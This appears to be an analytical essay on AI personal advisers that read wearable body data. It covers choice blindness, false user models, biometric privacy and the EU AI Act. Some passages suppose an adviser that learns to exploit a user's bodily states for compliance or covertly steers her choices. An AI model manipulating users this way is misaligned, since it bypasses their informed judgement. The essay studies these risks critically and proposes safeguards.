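An adviser also tells users what it has stored about their views, and this record can be wrong. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied how people respond to false records of their own choices. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes how the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs on some trials. People could be led to explain why they had preferred the face they had rejected, an effect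 the researchers call choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, extended the method to moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a strip of paper that stuck to the back of the clipboard when the person turned the page, revealing a new set in which two statements had the opposite meaning. Someone who had just agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

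The experimenter then asked each person to read some answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than the others.

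Hall and colleagues told their participants about the trick straight afterwards, so the study could not show whether the new opinions would last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) checked opinions again after a week. They asked 140 students in Lund about political issues on a tablet, which then moved two of each student's answers across the midpoint of the scale. The students corrected about half of these changes. When they accepted a false answer, they were on its side of the issue 73% of the time a few minutes later and 41% of the time after a week. Of the unaltered answers, 12% had crossed the midpoint after a week.

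People who accept a false answer may have had weaker opinions to begin with, so it is safer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones. By that comparison, the effect was modest. Without any argument from the experimenters, the false record moved opinions by about 13 points out of 100 within minutes, and about 5 points of that change remained a week later.

Half of the students also had to give reasons for the answers on the screen. Among the false answers that students accepted, giving reasons increased the immediate shift by about 10 points. Across all the false answers, corrected ones included, it made no significant difference. The students who gave reasons also corrected somewhat more of the false answers, so asking for reasons may help some people notice a false answer and lead others to persuade themselves that it is right. Strandberg and colleagues report that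 a second experiment, with 232 people, fully replicated their findings.

This complicates Lang's proposal that an adviser and its user should exchange reasons. If the adviser wrongly tells the guest that she wanted to give up meat in January, she may fluently defend a resolution she never made. The adviser would do better to quote her exact words, with the date, than to summarise them.

Real decisions seem harder to change than survey answers. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the method in Argentina before a presidential election. Online participants let 55% of the altered answers stand. The researchers then told them that their answers placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% of these people changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group whose answers had not been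 altered, a difference that was not significant. In a smaller face-to-face version, nobody who supported a candidate switched. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters in the United States see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least momentarily.

The Argentine participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they didn't correct the alterations. Rieznik and colleagues interpret this as unconscious detection. But part of the gap may exist simply because every altered answer sat near the middle of the scale, where people tend to feel less sure. Still, if a user confirms something about herself without much confidence, an adviser has a reason to check its records.

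### How a wrong reading enters the user model

Amazon's Bee wristband told Eadicicco that she was anxious about moving house, and she knew this was wrong. Another user might wonder whether the device had detected something they had missed, and agree with it. If an adviser counted that agreement as independent evidence, it would become more confident in its wrong conclusion.

Say the adviser starts with a 30% chance that the user is anxious about the move. It assumes that 90% of anxious people would agree with the suggestion, and only 10% of the rest. When she agrees, it calculates

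P(anxious | she agrees) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 79%

But if half of the people who aren't anxious would also go along with the suggestion, the correct figure is only 44%. If the adviser raises the subject again a week later, gets the same answer and treats it as new evidence, its estimate rises to 97%. All these figures are invented. The choice blindness experiments suggest that half of people could accept a false suggestion about their opinions, but they didn't test feelings.

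The user's behaviour can also appear to confirm the error. If a user photographs a favourite corner of her apartment because Bee told her to, the picture shows that she follows suggestions, but an adviser could easily mistake it for a sign that she is attached to her home. Being told that she is anxious could also raise her pulse, which may add to the confusion.

An adviser's mistaken reading of a user's body signals may eventually become true. A user who hears often enough that she is anxious about moving may start to worry about it, and her later reports will then match the model. A developer who scores the adviser against those reports will see its accuracy improve, partly because the adviser has changed the user. The damage is greater when the reading concerns her values. Suppose the adviser wrongly tells a user that her body reacts to meat with disgust, and she becomes a vegetarian because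 of it. She may sincerely endorse the change, but a considered value has to survive informed reflection, and her reflection relied on a false report about herself.

Amazon lets users mark an insight as inaccurate, but this catches only the errors they recognise. A better safeguard is for the adviser to ask users for their own account before showing them its reading of their body signals, and to store the two separately. It could also label each entry in the user model by its origin, and give more weight to what users say unprompted than to suggestions they agree with. To measure its own influence, the adviser could, with users' permission, withhold its readings on randomly chosen days and check whether users' reports agree with the sensors less often on those days.

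### A chatbot that reads its opponent's body

Some researchers have deliberately used body data to persuade people. *The Effects of False Physiological Feedback and Subject Relevance upon Belief Acceptance* (Beck and Davis, 1982) gave smokers and non-smokers false heart rate readings while they watched an antismoking message. People accepted the message more readily when the readings suggested a more intense reaction. A health adviser could use the same method to try to help its user, but it would have to deceive them.

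Real readings can also help a chatbot persuade someone, if it uses them to choose its words. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people, who each had four spoken conversations with a chatbot in virtual reality. The participants picked topics they had a clear position on, such as AI ethics or the cost of living, and the chatbot argued the opposite in replies of at most two sentences. Their headsets measured heart rate and pupil size. In half the conversations, the chatbot received a summary of how much these signals had varied during each turn, along with the person's resting values.

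Participants did not know this during the first two conversations. On average, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness in those conversations at 3.75 out of 7 when it received their signals and 2.33 when it did not, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Even with the signals, the average was slightly below the middle of the scale.

Their opinions also moved. Across all four conversations, people shifted at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale, though the confidence interval (0.06 to 1.07) only just excludes zero. Wei and colleagues measured opinions immediately after each conversation, so it is unknown whether the shift lasted even a day.

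It is also unclear whether the signals themselves caused the persuasion. With sensing on, the chatbot received both the signals and instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals; with sensing off, it received neither. In an earlier test, Wei's group separated the signals from the instructions and asked four researchers whether the chatbot's replies were adapted to emotion.

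| What the chatbot received | Judgements that found adaptation (of 252) |
|---|---|
| Signals and instructions | 251 |
| Instructions only | 38 |
| Signals only | 7 |
| Neither | 18 |

The instructions alone rarely produced visible adaptation, which is some evidence that the signals mattered. But the judges were looking for signs of emotion, and the instructions could have made the chatbot more persuasive in other ways. With sensing on, it asked fewer questions and made more direct statements. A stronger experiment would give the chatbot the same instructions but with another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people equally well, reading their own body signals would not explain its success.

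The sample was small and came from a university, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. Current models might make better use of body signals, or might be so persuasive without them that the signals add little. Wei and colleagues cite large studies in which tailoring messages to personal characteristics added little to a strong general argument. Unlike these characteristics, body signals change during a conversation, but one study of this size can't show how much that matters.

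A personal adviser isn't supposed to argue against its user, although Lang's version tries to move the user towards the person she wants to be. If developers reward the adviser whenever the user follows its advice, it could learn which bodily states make her likely to say yes and exploit them without being instructed to.

### Choosing the moment to ask

An adviser could also influence a decision by choosing when to ask for it. *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets et al., 2015) tracked people's eyes as they considered two answers to a moral question. A computer picked one answer at random as the target. Once the person had looked at the target for a set time, the computer ended deliberation and asked for a choice. People chose the target about 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, although the computer had given them no argument for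 it.

Newell and Le Pelley (2018) challenged this result in *Perceptual but not complex moral judgments can be biased by exploiting the dynamics of eye-gaze*. The method worked for simple judgements about what people saw, but not for complex moral ones, so the effect on moral choices is in doubt.

If the effect is real, it may arise because people's gaze tends to shift towards the option they are about to choose. The computer may have prompted some of them while they briefly favoured an answer they would have reconsidered, so looking at an answer need not make people believe it. An adviser with access to smart glasses could do the same by accident, for instance by asking "Shall I book it?" whenever its user's eyes settled on a flight. A badly timed question would matter more for a one-tap purchase than for a decision made over several days, which would give the user time to reconsider.

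### Would it help to tell the user?

Telling people that a chatbot is sensing their body signals may make it seem less persuasive without making them harder to persuade. Before the third conversation, Wei's group told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. Ratings of its persuasiveness then dropped, and the advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that participants' opinions moved any less. One participant said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Because the disclosure always came halfway through the session, the experiment can't separate its effect from that of boredom or practice.

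Disclosure after the event looks even weaker. Valins told some participants that the heartbeats had been faked, and he subtitled the resulting paper, *Persistent effects of information about internal reactions*, "ineffectiveness of debriefing". He thought that people persuade themselves when they hear the false heartbeat. Someone who has found her own reasons for liking a picture can keep them after learning that the heartbeat was fake.

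Wei and colleagues recommend a mode with no sensing, which a user could switch on during a conversation without losing the service. It should remove both the signals and the instructions to act on them. This would not be enough for a personal adviser, because its model of the user may already contain conclusions drawn from months of readings. The adviser would also have to set those conclusions aside, which it can do only if it has recorded where each one came from.

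They also want the adaptation to be open to inspection. An indicator would show when the system is using body data to shape its replies, and a log would record which signals it received and which instructions were active. Few users would read the log, but auditors could, and regulators would struggle to enforce a ban on manipulation without it. Even a complete log would not show how the signals changed a particular reply, but the adviser could generate the reply without them and let the user compare the two. Wei's group didn't test any of these remedies.

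Careful wording is the easiest precaution. The adviser claims much less by saying "Your pulse was higher than usual between eight and nine" than by saying "You were stressed at dinner", and the experiment by Hollis and colleagues gives a good reason to avoid the second. But Valins used no words for emotions, and a plain heartbeat still changed what people reported. A user who sees only a number will try to interpret it and may settle on whatever is on her mind.

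The order of the conversation may therefore matter more than the wording. In the guest's case, the adviser could ask what has changed and record her answer, including how sure she is, before mentioning her four hours of sleep. It should still tell her afterwards that the short night was one reason for the question. If she has already described the visit to her sister's farm, the record will show that she gave that explanation before the adviser mentioned her sleep.

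## What else does the data reveal, and who can get it?

The adviser asked the guest about her change of mind partly because her watch had recorded four hours of sleep. That record stays in her history after she answers, along with her pulse, her movements and whatever the adviser has concluded from them. Other people may want that history for reasons unrelated to helping her.

Biometric and behavioural data can identify a person very accurately, even though it is a poor guide to her values. In a 2023 study, a computer used 100 seconds of head and hand movement to pick the right person out of more than 55,000 in 94% of cases. Guesses about health or politics are much less accurate, but they can still do harm. Engineers can limit who sees the raw readings, but an AI adviser needs a readable profile of its user, and no technical protection fully prevents someone else from reading that profile.

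### Why consent to sensor data is hard to give

The guest chooses what to tell her adviser when she types a message, but her watch records her pulse all day, including at moments she would rather keep private. The readings are also hard to fake. Nair, Rack and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, point out that movement patterns are largely subconscious and deeply ingrained, so people struggle to disguise them. She also can't replace her way of moving if someone steals the data, as she could a stolen password.

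Recordings can reveal more about a user after she has shared them, because researchers can run new models on old data. This may take little extra work. A model that recognises people from their movements can often learn to guess their gender if researchers label its training recordings with genders instead of names, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of 134 papers by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues. *OpenMHC* (2026), a set of tests for models that use iPhone and Apple Watch data, already covers 32 outcomes, including 12 medical conditions or risks, eight vital signs or blood measures, and five aspects of mental well-being.

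A user who agrees to share her step count today is agreeing to inferences that nobody can list yet, because better models can find more in the same data. They can also find more in old text messages, but she can at least read a message and see roughly what it reveals. An adviser could ask for permission again before it draws a new kind of conclusion, but that would help only with data it controls, not with copies that other companies already hold.

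### Recognising a person from her movements

*Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings from Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice blocks in time with music. Some players install an extension called BeatLeader, which uploads a recording of their head and hand movements with each score so that others can check the score. The researchers trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 players, then tested it on recordings from separate sessions.

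| Movement available to the model | Players it identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 73% |
| 1 minute | 93% |
| 100 seconds | 94% |

A random guess among 55,541 equally likely people would be right about 0.002% of the time. Identifying one of them takes about 15.8 bits of information (log₂ 55,541), because each bit halves the number of candidates. The researchers estimate that eight measurements, which mostly reflect height and arm length, supplied about 12 bits, enough to distinguish about 4,000 people. The rest came from how people moved. The model identified players with at least 100 recordings more than 99.5% of the time, probably because practice had made their movements more consistent.

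Beat Saber makes people easier to identify than daily life would, since players respond to the same patterns of blocks again and again. In *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied a more ordinary activity, recording 183 people who met in virtual reality once a week for classes that included group discussions. When the training and test data came from the same sessions, the model could identify everyone. When it was trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it was right 78% of the time given two full sessions, and 49% given about five minutes.

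Identification became gradually harder as the gap between recordings grew. Miller and colleagues estimated that the chance of their model ranking the right person above a random other person fell from 86% after one week to 74% after seven. An old recording therefore becomes less useful for identifying someone, but seven weeks are far from enough to make it anonymous.

Heartbeats can identify people too. Rahmani (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, matched ECG recordings from 109 people across datasets with 85% accuracy. The method wrongly matched 15.6% of people outside the known group to someone in it, and failed to match 12.8% of the people who were in it.

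These errors matter more in a large collection. Suppose 1,000 anonymous ECGs include ten from people whose heart recordings an attacker already has. At Rahmani's error rates, the attacker would correctly match about nine of the ten but wrongly match about 154 of the other 990. Only about one match in 19 would be correct. The method would threaten the privacy of the nine and attach somebody else's medical history to many of the others.

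### Guessing at health, income and politics

Nair, Rack and their colleagues surveyed 1,006 Beat Saber players to find out what else movement reveals. They turned the answers into 50 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a player was tall or short, and trained a model to answer each one from up to 100 recordings per player. Both answers were equally common in the tests, so guessing would have been right half the time.

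| Attribute | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Height | 87% |
| Country | 82% |
| Age | 78% |
| Ethnicity | 70% |
| Income | 69% |
| Substance use | 64% |
| Any mental disability | 63% |
| Any physical disability | 62% |
| Political orientation | 58% |
| Has had COVID-19 | 55% |

The model did significantly better than chance on 41 of the 50 questions. With that many questions, two or three would pass the usual test of significance by luck. Predictions of political orientation were only just significant, and those of COVID-19 were not. For measurements such as height, the researchers usually left out people near the middle, which makes the task easier. They also warn that the model may have inferred some attributes from others, for example marital status from age. Predictions of people's values from their browsing may have relied on the same kind of shortcut.

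Everyone in the survey had agreed to let the researchers do this. Other players had published their recordings too, so that people could verify their scores. Anyone who can view those recordings could try to guess the players' health or income without asking.

Watches and phones support a wider range of health predictions. Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensor Data*, trained a model on data from about 162,000 volunteers in a study sponsored by Apple and tested it on 57 health-related tasks. They hope to use such data to tell, for example, whether someone has smoked, takes beta blockers or is pregnant. But sensor data doesn't always add much. A model in *Beyond the Clinic* (2025) predicted heart failure well without wearable data (an AUROC of 0.86), and adding that data improved the result by only about 2%. An insurer that holds a customer's medical records might learn little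 more from her watch, while an employer without those records could learn a lot.

There is less evidence about the inferences a personal adviser would be built to make. Ibragimov and colleagues found 62 papers in which researchers tried to extract private information from movements of the eyes, face, head, hands or body. Forty-nine were about recognising people, seven about emotions or mental states, and only three about behaviour, intentions or preferences.

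### Accurate and inaccurate profiles

An accurate profile can harm a person by revealing information she chose not to share. An employer might learn that she is pregnant before she has announced it. If her adviser has noted that she tries to avoid meat but eats it when she is tired, a restaurant app with access to that note could send her offers for meat dishes at ten in the evening, when she is likely to be tired.

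Inaccurate profiles can do just as much damage. Suppose that one in five job applicants has a mental disability, and that an employer screens them with a model that is right about 63% of those who have one and 63% of those who don't. About 70% of the people it flags would have no mental disability. An applicant who was wrongly flagged might be rejected without ever learning why, and so have no chance to object.

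Errors about values could be even harder to correct. If the guest had a stroke and could no longer speak, her family might consult her adviser about her treatment. A false entry that she would accept any treatment to live longer could then determine her care, and she would be unable to fix it.

### The route of one reading

Suppose the guest's pulse rises at 8:14 p.m., as her host brings in the lamb. The table shows where that reading goes in an imaginary adviser that runs partly on a company's servers.

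| Place | What it holds | Who might obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Light readings and an estimate of her pulse | The manufacturer; a thief |
| Phone | Her pulse through the day, with times and places | Apps she has given access to; a partner or thief who can unlock the phone; the police |
| Cloud storage | Months or years of readings | The company, unless she alone holds the key; hackers; a court; advertisers, if the company shares the data |
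| Model provider | Her question, with a summary of the readings | The provider and its contractors; a court, if the provider keeps a copy |
| User model | "Tends to give in when a host offers meat" | Anyone who can open the adviser or question it; an insurer or employer, if she agrees to share it |

Ibragimov and colleagues observe that people usually obtain movement data through a product's normal operation, such as an app's permissions or a public leaderboard. The administrators of one such leaderboard, BeatLeader, gave Nair, Guo and their colleagues nearly 2.7 million recordings, which other users could already view. The site's privacy policy allowed data analysis, but players who shared their scores may not have expected to be part of a study on how to identify them.

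Courts have also used this kind of data. In 2022 a Connecticut jury convicted a man of murdering his wife after prosecutors showed that her Fitbit had recorded movement nearly an hour after the time he gave for her death. The best-known advertising case involves information that users typed in. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the period-tracking app Flo of passing health information to outside companies, including the analytics arms of Facebook and Google, after promising to keep it private. Flo settled without admitting wrongdoing. A company could pass on sensor readings in the same way.

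An employer or insurer is more likely to ask for the data than to steal it. It might offer a discount to people who share their readings, so that refusing costs money. BGR's *Dreame's AI Tracking Tech Raises Major Questions About The Future Of Privacy* describes how a thief could read the history on a stolen phone or smart ring, or intercept data while a device syncs, though these are possibilities rather than reported thefts. The article says a healthcare record can sell for up to $250 on criminal markets, compared with $5.40 for a payment card, but a log of someone's pulse isn't a full healthcare record and may be worth much less.

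People who run the networks that carry the data may also learn something from it. In *Movement- and Traffic-based User Identification in Commercial Virtual Reality Applications* (2025), researchers identified users of four virtual reality games from their network traffic alone, with about 80% accuracy. The owner of a Wi-Fi network might therefore recognise a user without access to her headset or account.

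### The people at the next table

The guest chose to wear her watch, but its microphone may also pick up the voice of her host, who made no such choice. Two features that Apple announced in September 2026 for its newest watches have made this a practical problem. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer presses a button twice. Siri Recap listens for as long as the wearer allows and writes summaries of conversations.

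In *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, Cox (2026) describes testing a pre-release version of Siri Recap over the Thanksgiving weekend and in a café. It summarised his chat with a barista, who didn't know the watch was listening. It also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had been typing and hadn't consciously heard these details, so the watch did more than help him remember. At home, it summarised his partner's therapy session and parts of a phone call in another room.

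Apple says in its documentation that Siri Recap prioritises conversations the wearer takes part in. One reporter's test of unfinished software shows that this can fail, but not how often. Apple also designed the feature not to identify speakers, though a summary may include any names people mention. Live Rewind plays a chime when the wearer uses it, but according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears*, Siri Recap gives people nearby no notice.

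Dhananjay Yadav, whose company NeoSapien sells a pendant that transcribes speech, wants manufacturers to ask for separate permissions. In an interview for *AI wearables can listen and watch* (Shivam, 2026), he argues that someone might agree to a transcript of a meeting but not to an analysis of their emotions, or to the use of their words to train an AI model. He also thinks the person who buys a device can't accept its terms for everyone they later meet.

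Apple's design suggests that engineers could separate transcription from emotion analysis to some extent. The phone turns speech into text and removes content that suggests tone before it sends a shortened version to Apple's servers. But a summary of a therapy session can still reveal a person's distress, even if no computer has analysed their voice.

It is also unclear how a stranger would refuse to be recorded. A light or chime can alert a barista that a device is listening, but he can't leave his counter every time he notices one. For one objection to apply to every device, each device would have to recognise his voice, which would require storing a voiceprint of someone who didn't want to be recorded. A wearer could avoid this by switching the microphone off whenever anyone objects, but that depends on the wearer's willingness to do so.

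An AI adviser that monitors only its user's body still collects some information about other people. If a user's pulse rises whenever a particular friend calls, the adviser's model of her may include a judgement about that friend. He has no way of knowing about this judgement, and her pulse may be rising for reasons unrelated to him.

### What each technical protection leaves exposed

Processing data on the user's own device keeps it away from company servers and from the hackers who attack them. Apple also encrypts saved summaries so that only the user's devices can decrypt them. These measures substantially protect users from the company itself and from a leak affecting millions of people at once, but they do little against someone who has the user's unlocked phone. A jealous partner could ask the guest's adviser what she feels guilty about, without having to find or understand her heart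 data. The loss of accuracy from processing on the device depends on how much worse a model small enough for a phone performs. Even Apple sends text to its servers to produce the summaries in Siri Recap.

A developer could also discard the raw signal and keep only features, which are summary figures such as hourly step counts. Features often retain the information that matters most for inference, though nobody can play back a conversation from the average pitch of a voice. *Beyond the Clinic* compared simple summaries of wearable data with the output of a general-purpose AI model that had processed the data in more detail. The summaries gave better predictions for all ten health outcomes, by 4.4% on average when the models used wearable data alone. Erturk and colleagues' model also worked from 27 summary measures, such as walking speed and resting heart rate. Features can identify people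 as well. The model that recognised Beat Saber players used 232 of them for each short stretch of movement. Keeping only features may therefore not reduce the accuracy of health predictions, but it offers little privacy because the features retain so much information.

Deletion protects only the data that a company deletes. Apple keeps no audio from Siri Recap, and its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, told Tom's Guide in *People are freaking out about the new 'always-listening' Apple Watches* that a recording that doesn't exist "can't get hacked". But Siri Recap still produces summaries, which users can set to delete themselves within a week, save, or export to other apps. National Law Review's *Apple's Siri Recap and the Rise of Ambient AI* warns companies that these summaries are new records, which may fall under rules on retaining documents and disclosing them in lawsuits.

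Deleting readings can also make a profile harder to correct. If the adviser erases the guest's pulse from that evening but keeps the note "anxious around her host", she can no longer point out that her pulse rose as she climbed the stairs. A safer rule would delete each conclusion along with the readings behind it, unless the guest has confirmed that conclusion. The adviser would then lose some long-term patterns, which are the most useful part of body data for understanding a person. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse this would make its advice.

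Federated learning lets a company improve a shared model without collecting its users' data in one place. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which the company averages across many devices. BGR reports that the wearables company Dreame uses this method in a pendant that tracks what people eat, but gives no measurement of its effect on accuracy. The changes can leak some information about the data behind them. Even if they leaked nothing, the improved model would return to each pendant and draw better conclusions about its wearer, and federated learning does not protect the resulting profile.

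Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published results. It limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result:

P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result with someone else's data in its place)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε at 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with her data as without it. This limit helps prevent what *Privacy-Preserving ECG Data Analysis with Differential Privacy* (2024) calls a reconstruction attack, in which someone combines published statistics to work out, for example, which patients in a heart study have diabetes.

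The cost in accuracy depends on how many people share the noise. Suppose a company publishes its users' average resting heart rate and treats every value as lying between 40 and 120 beats a minute. A standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

√2 × (120 − 40) / (number of users × ε)

With ε at 1, the noise is about 0.01 beats a minute for 10,000 users, which nobody would notice, but about 113 for one user, which makes the figure useless. A personal adviser has only one user and needs to know her heart rate, which is what differential privacy hides. The method also doesn't stop anyone from applying general findings to her. If a study shows that a certain pattern of sleep predicts depression, an insurer who sees her sleep record can infer her risk whether or not she took part in the study.

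Developers can instead distort a recording just enough to hide whose it is, but many tests of this approach are too easy. Of the 50 papers on such defences that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 26 tested them only against attackers who didn't know the data had been altered. Attackers who do know can train on altered recordings, and they consistently do better. If a headset disguises only the user's eye movements, attackers can use her head movements to identify her instead.

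These protections apply mainly to readings on their way to the adviser, or to data that a company pools from many users. The entry "tends to give in when a host offers meat" has to remain specific, accurate and attached to one person, or the adviser can't use it. The guest could ask her adviser to keep fewer such entries, to show her each one before storing it, and to require her passcode before discussing the most sensitive ones. These measures would reduce what a thief or a partner could learn, but they might not help if a court ordered her to hand over the profile, or if an insurer made her premium depend on it.

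## What does the law allow?

In the European Union and the United States, a company may generally sell the dinner guest an adviser that measures her pulse, as long as it explains what it collects and gets her consent where required. Inferring her convictions from her pulse is legally riskier. In the EU, a ban that has applied since February 2025 may cover such inferences even if she asks for them. In the United States, their legality depends mostly on which state she lives in.

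### How the EU defines biometric data

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts strict duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and requires companies to tell people about certain others. Three definitions in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* largely determine how the Act treats a personal adviser:

- Biometric data is personal data that results from specific technical processing and relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
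- An emotion recognition system is an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.
- A biometric categorisation system is an AI system whose purpose is to assign people to specific categories using their biometric data. The definition leaves out features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

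The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept these definitions, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows. The second definition is broad because it includes "intentions", so smart glasses that predicted from the guest's gaze that she was about to take the meat could count as an emotion recognition system.

It is unclear whether a pulse is biometric data under the EU's AI Act. The Act's definition is similar to the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, but omits the GDPR's condition that the data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) note this difference and include heartbeats, eye tracking and EEG among biometric measurements. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and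 a smartwatch maker could cite Recital 14 in the Act's preamble, which ties the definition to the GDPR's.

The same recital also mentions recognising emotions as a use of biometric data, which suggests that the data need not identify anyone. Even if a court required identification, a heartbeat might qualify, since ECG recordings can identify people. A company would be wise to assume that the Act covers pulse data.

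Stress is harder to classify. The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion, so an adviser that infers tiredness from a short night is not recognising an emotion. But the European Commission warns employers against general stress monitoring and using stress levels to measure anxiety, which suggests that it treats at least some stress detection as emotion recognition. A watchmaker could reply that its stress score describes the body, not a feeling. The definition depends on a system's purpose, and sales material is evidence of that purpose, so two watches with the same formula could fall under different rules if one were marketed as tracking "recovery" and the other as tracking "how you feel".

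### Emotions at work and at school

Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission explains the ban by pointing to the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor. The ban therefore doesn't cover an adviser that the guest uses at dinner, but it would cover one that her employer used to track her mood. Similarly, a language-learning app may read emotions if the learner chooses it privately, but a school can't require its students to use that app. The medical exception doesn't let an employer use such a system to look for signs of burnout.

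The guidelines define a workplace broadly, including virtual spaces and self-employment. Read literally, the ban could apply to a freelance translator whose adviser checks her stress while she decides whether to accept a client. The ban is meant to protect workers from their employers, and she has no employer, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

### Inferring a conviction because the user asked

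The ban on biometric categorisation is a bigger problem for a personal adviser because it applies everywhere. It covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban might apply if the guest asks her adviser to work out from her pulse and gaze at meals whether she really believes that eating animals is wrong. The European Commission lists five conditions that must all be met for it to apply.

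| Condition | Does the guest's adviser meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, a company sells it |
| It is a biometric categorisation system | Probably, if it labels her an "ethical vegetarian"; less clearly, if it describes her in its own words |
| It categorises people individually | Yes, if it categorises her at all |
| It uses their biometric data | Yes for pulse and gaze, according to the guidelines; no for grocery receipts |
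| Its aim is to infer one of the listed characteristics | Only if her view about meat is a philosophical belief |

The Act doesn't define "philosophical belief". British employment tribunals, whose decisions don't bind EU courts, rejected vegetarianism as a protected belief in 2019 and accepted ethical veganism in 2020. If the adviser inferred that the guest was a Catholic or a socialist, that would almost certainly meet the last condition.

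Her request doesn't clearly solve the problem, because this ban has no exception for consent. The Act does exempt people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of a "deployer", its term for a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. But the company must still comply with the Act, even when the user is exempt. The guidelines give the example of an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system privately, and the same reasoning would apply to a banned system. The company could hardly call the feature strictly necessary either, since the adviser could ask the guest what she believes.

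There are good arguments that the ban should not apply when a user asks for inferences about herself. The European Commission justifies the ban by the risk of discrimination and notes that people may not know what others infer about them. Its examples include a social media platform that guesses users' politics from their photos to send them political messages. A user who asks about herself does not face either danger in the same way. The Commission's guidelines also recommend interpreting the bans narrowly, because a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But even a narrow interpretation does not create an exception for consent. Unless the Court of Justice of the European Union rules otherwise, selling a feature that makes these inferences would be a serious legal risk.

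The company couldn't defend itself by showing that the feature doesn't work. One of the guidelines' examples of a banned system merely "claims to be capable" of deducing someone's religion from their tattoos or face. Research has found device data to be a poor guide to values, so a company could be fined for inferences barely better than guesses.

A safer design would show the guest when her pulse rose, ask what she makes of it and store only her answer, so the user model would record her belief as her own statement. The ban also doesn't cover inferences from app use or browsing. An AI adviser could guess that a user was religious from their use of a Bible app without breaking this part of the AI Act, though the GDPR would still apply.

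### Manipulation that does little harm

Article 5 also bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The European Commission says that nobody has to intend the manipulation, so the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques because its training rewarded them.

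If a company sold the chatbot that secretly read people's pulse and pupils while arguing with them, the hidden sensing might count as a manipulative technique. The guidelines give a similar example of manipulation, in which an advertiser secretly reads consumers' emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But the ban would probably not apply to the chatbot, because a small change of opinion about the cost of living would hardly be significant harm.

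The Commission concludes that a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users quit smoking isn't likely to cause significant harm. By that reasoning, an adviser could covertly steer the guest away from meat without breaking the ban, even though this would bypass the judgement it was supposed to serve. EU consumer law might still forbid this, since its rules on misleading and aggressive business practices, unlike the ban, don't require significant harm.

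### Notices now, stricter duties later

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must also inform the people exposed to them. Those who break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

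The second duty doesn't cover private users, because they aren't deployers. If the guest's smart glasses judge her host's mood, this rule doesn't require her to tell him. Whether the company must notify the guest herself depends on whether it is a deployer as well as the seller. That is more plausible if the company runs the adviser on its own servers than if the adviser runs entirely on her phone.

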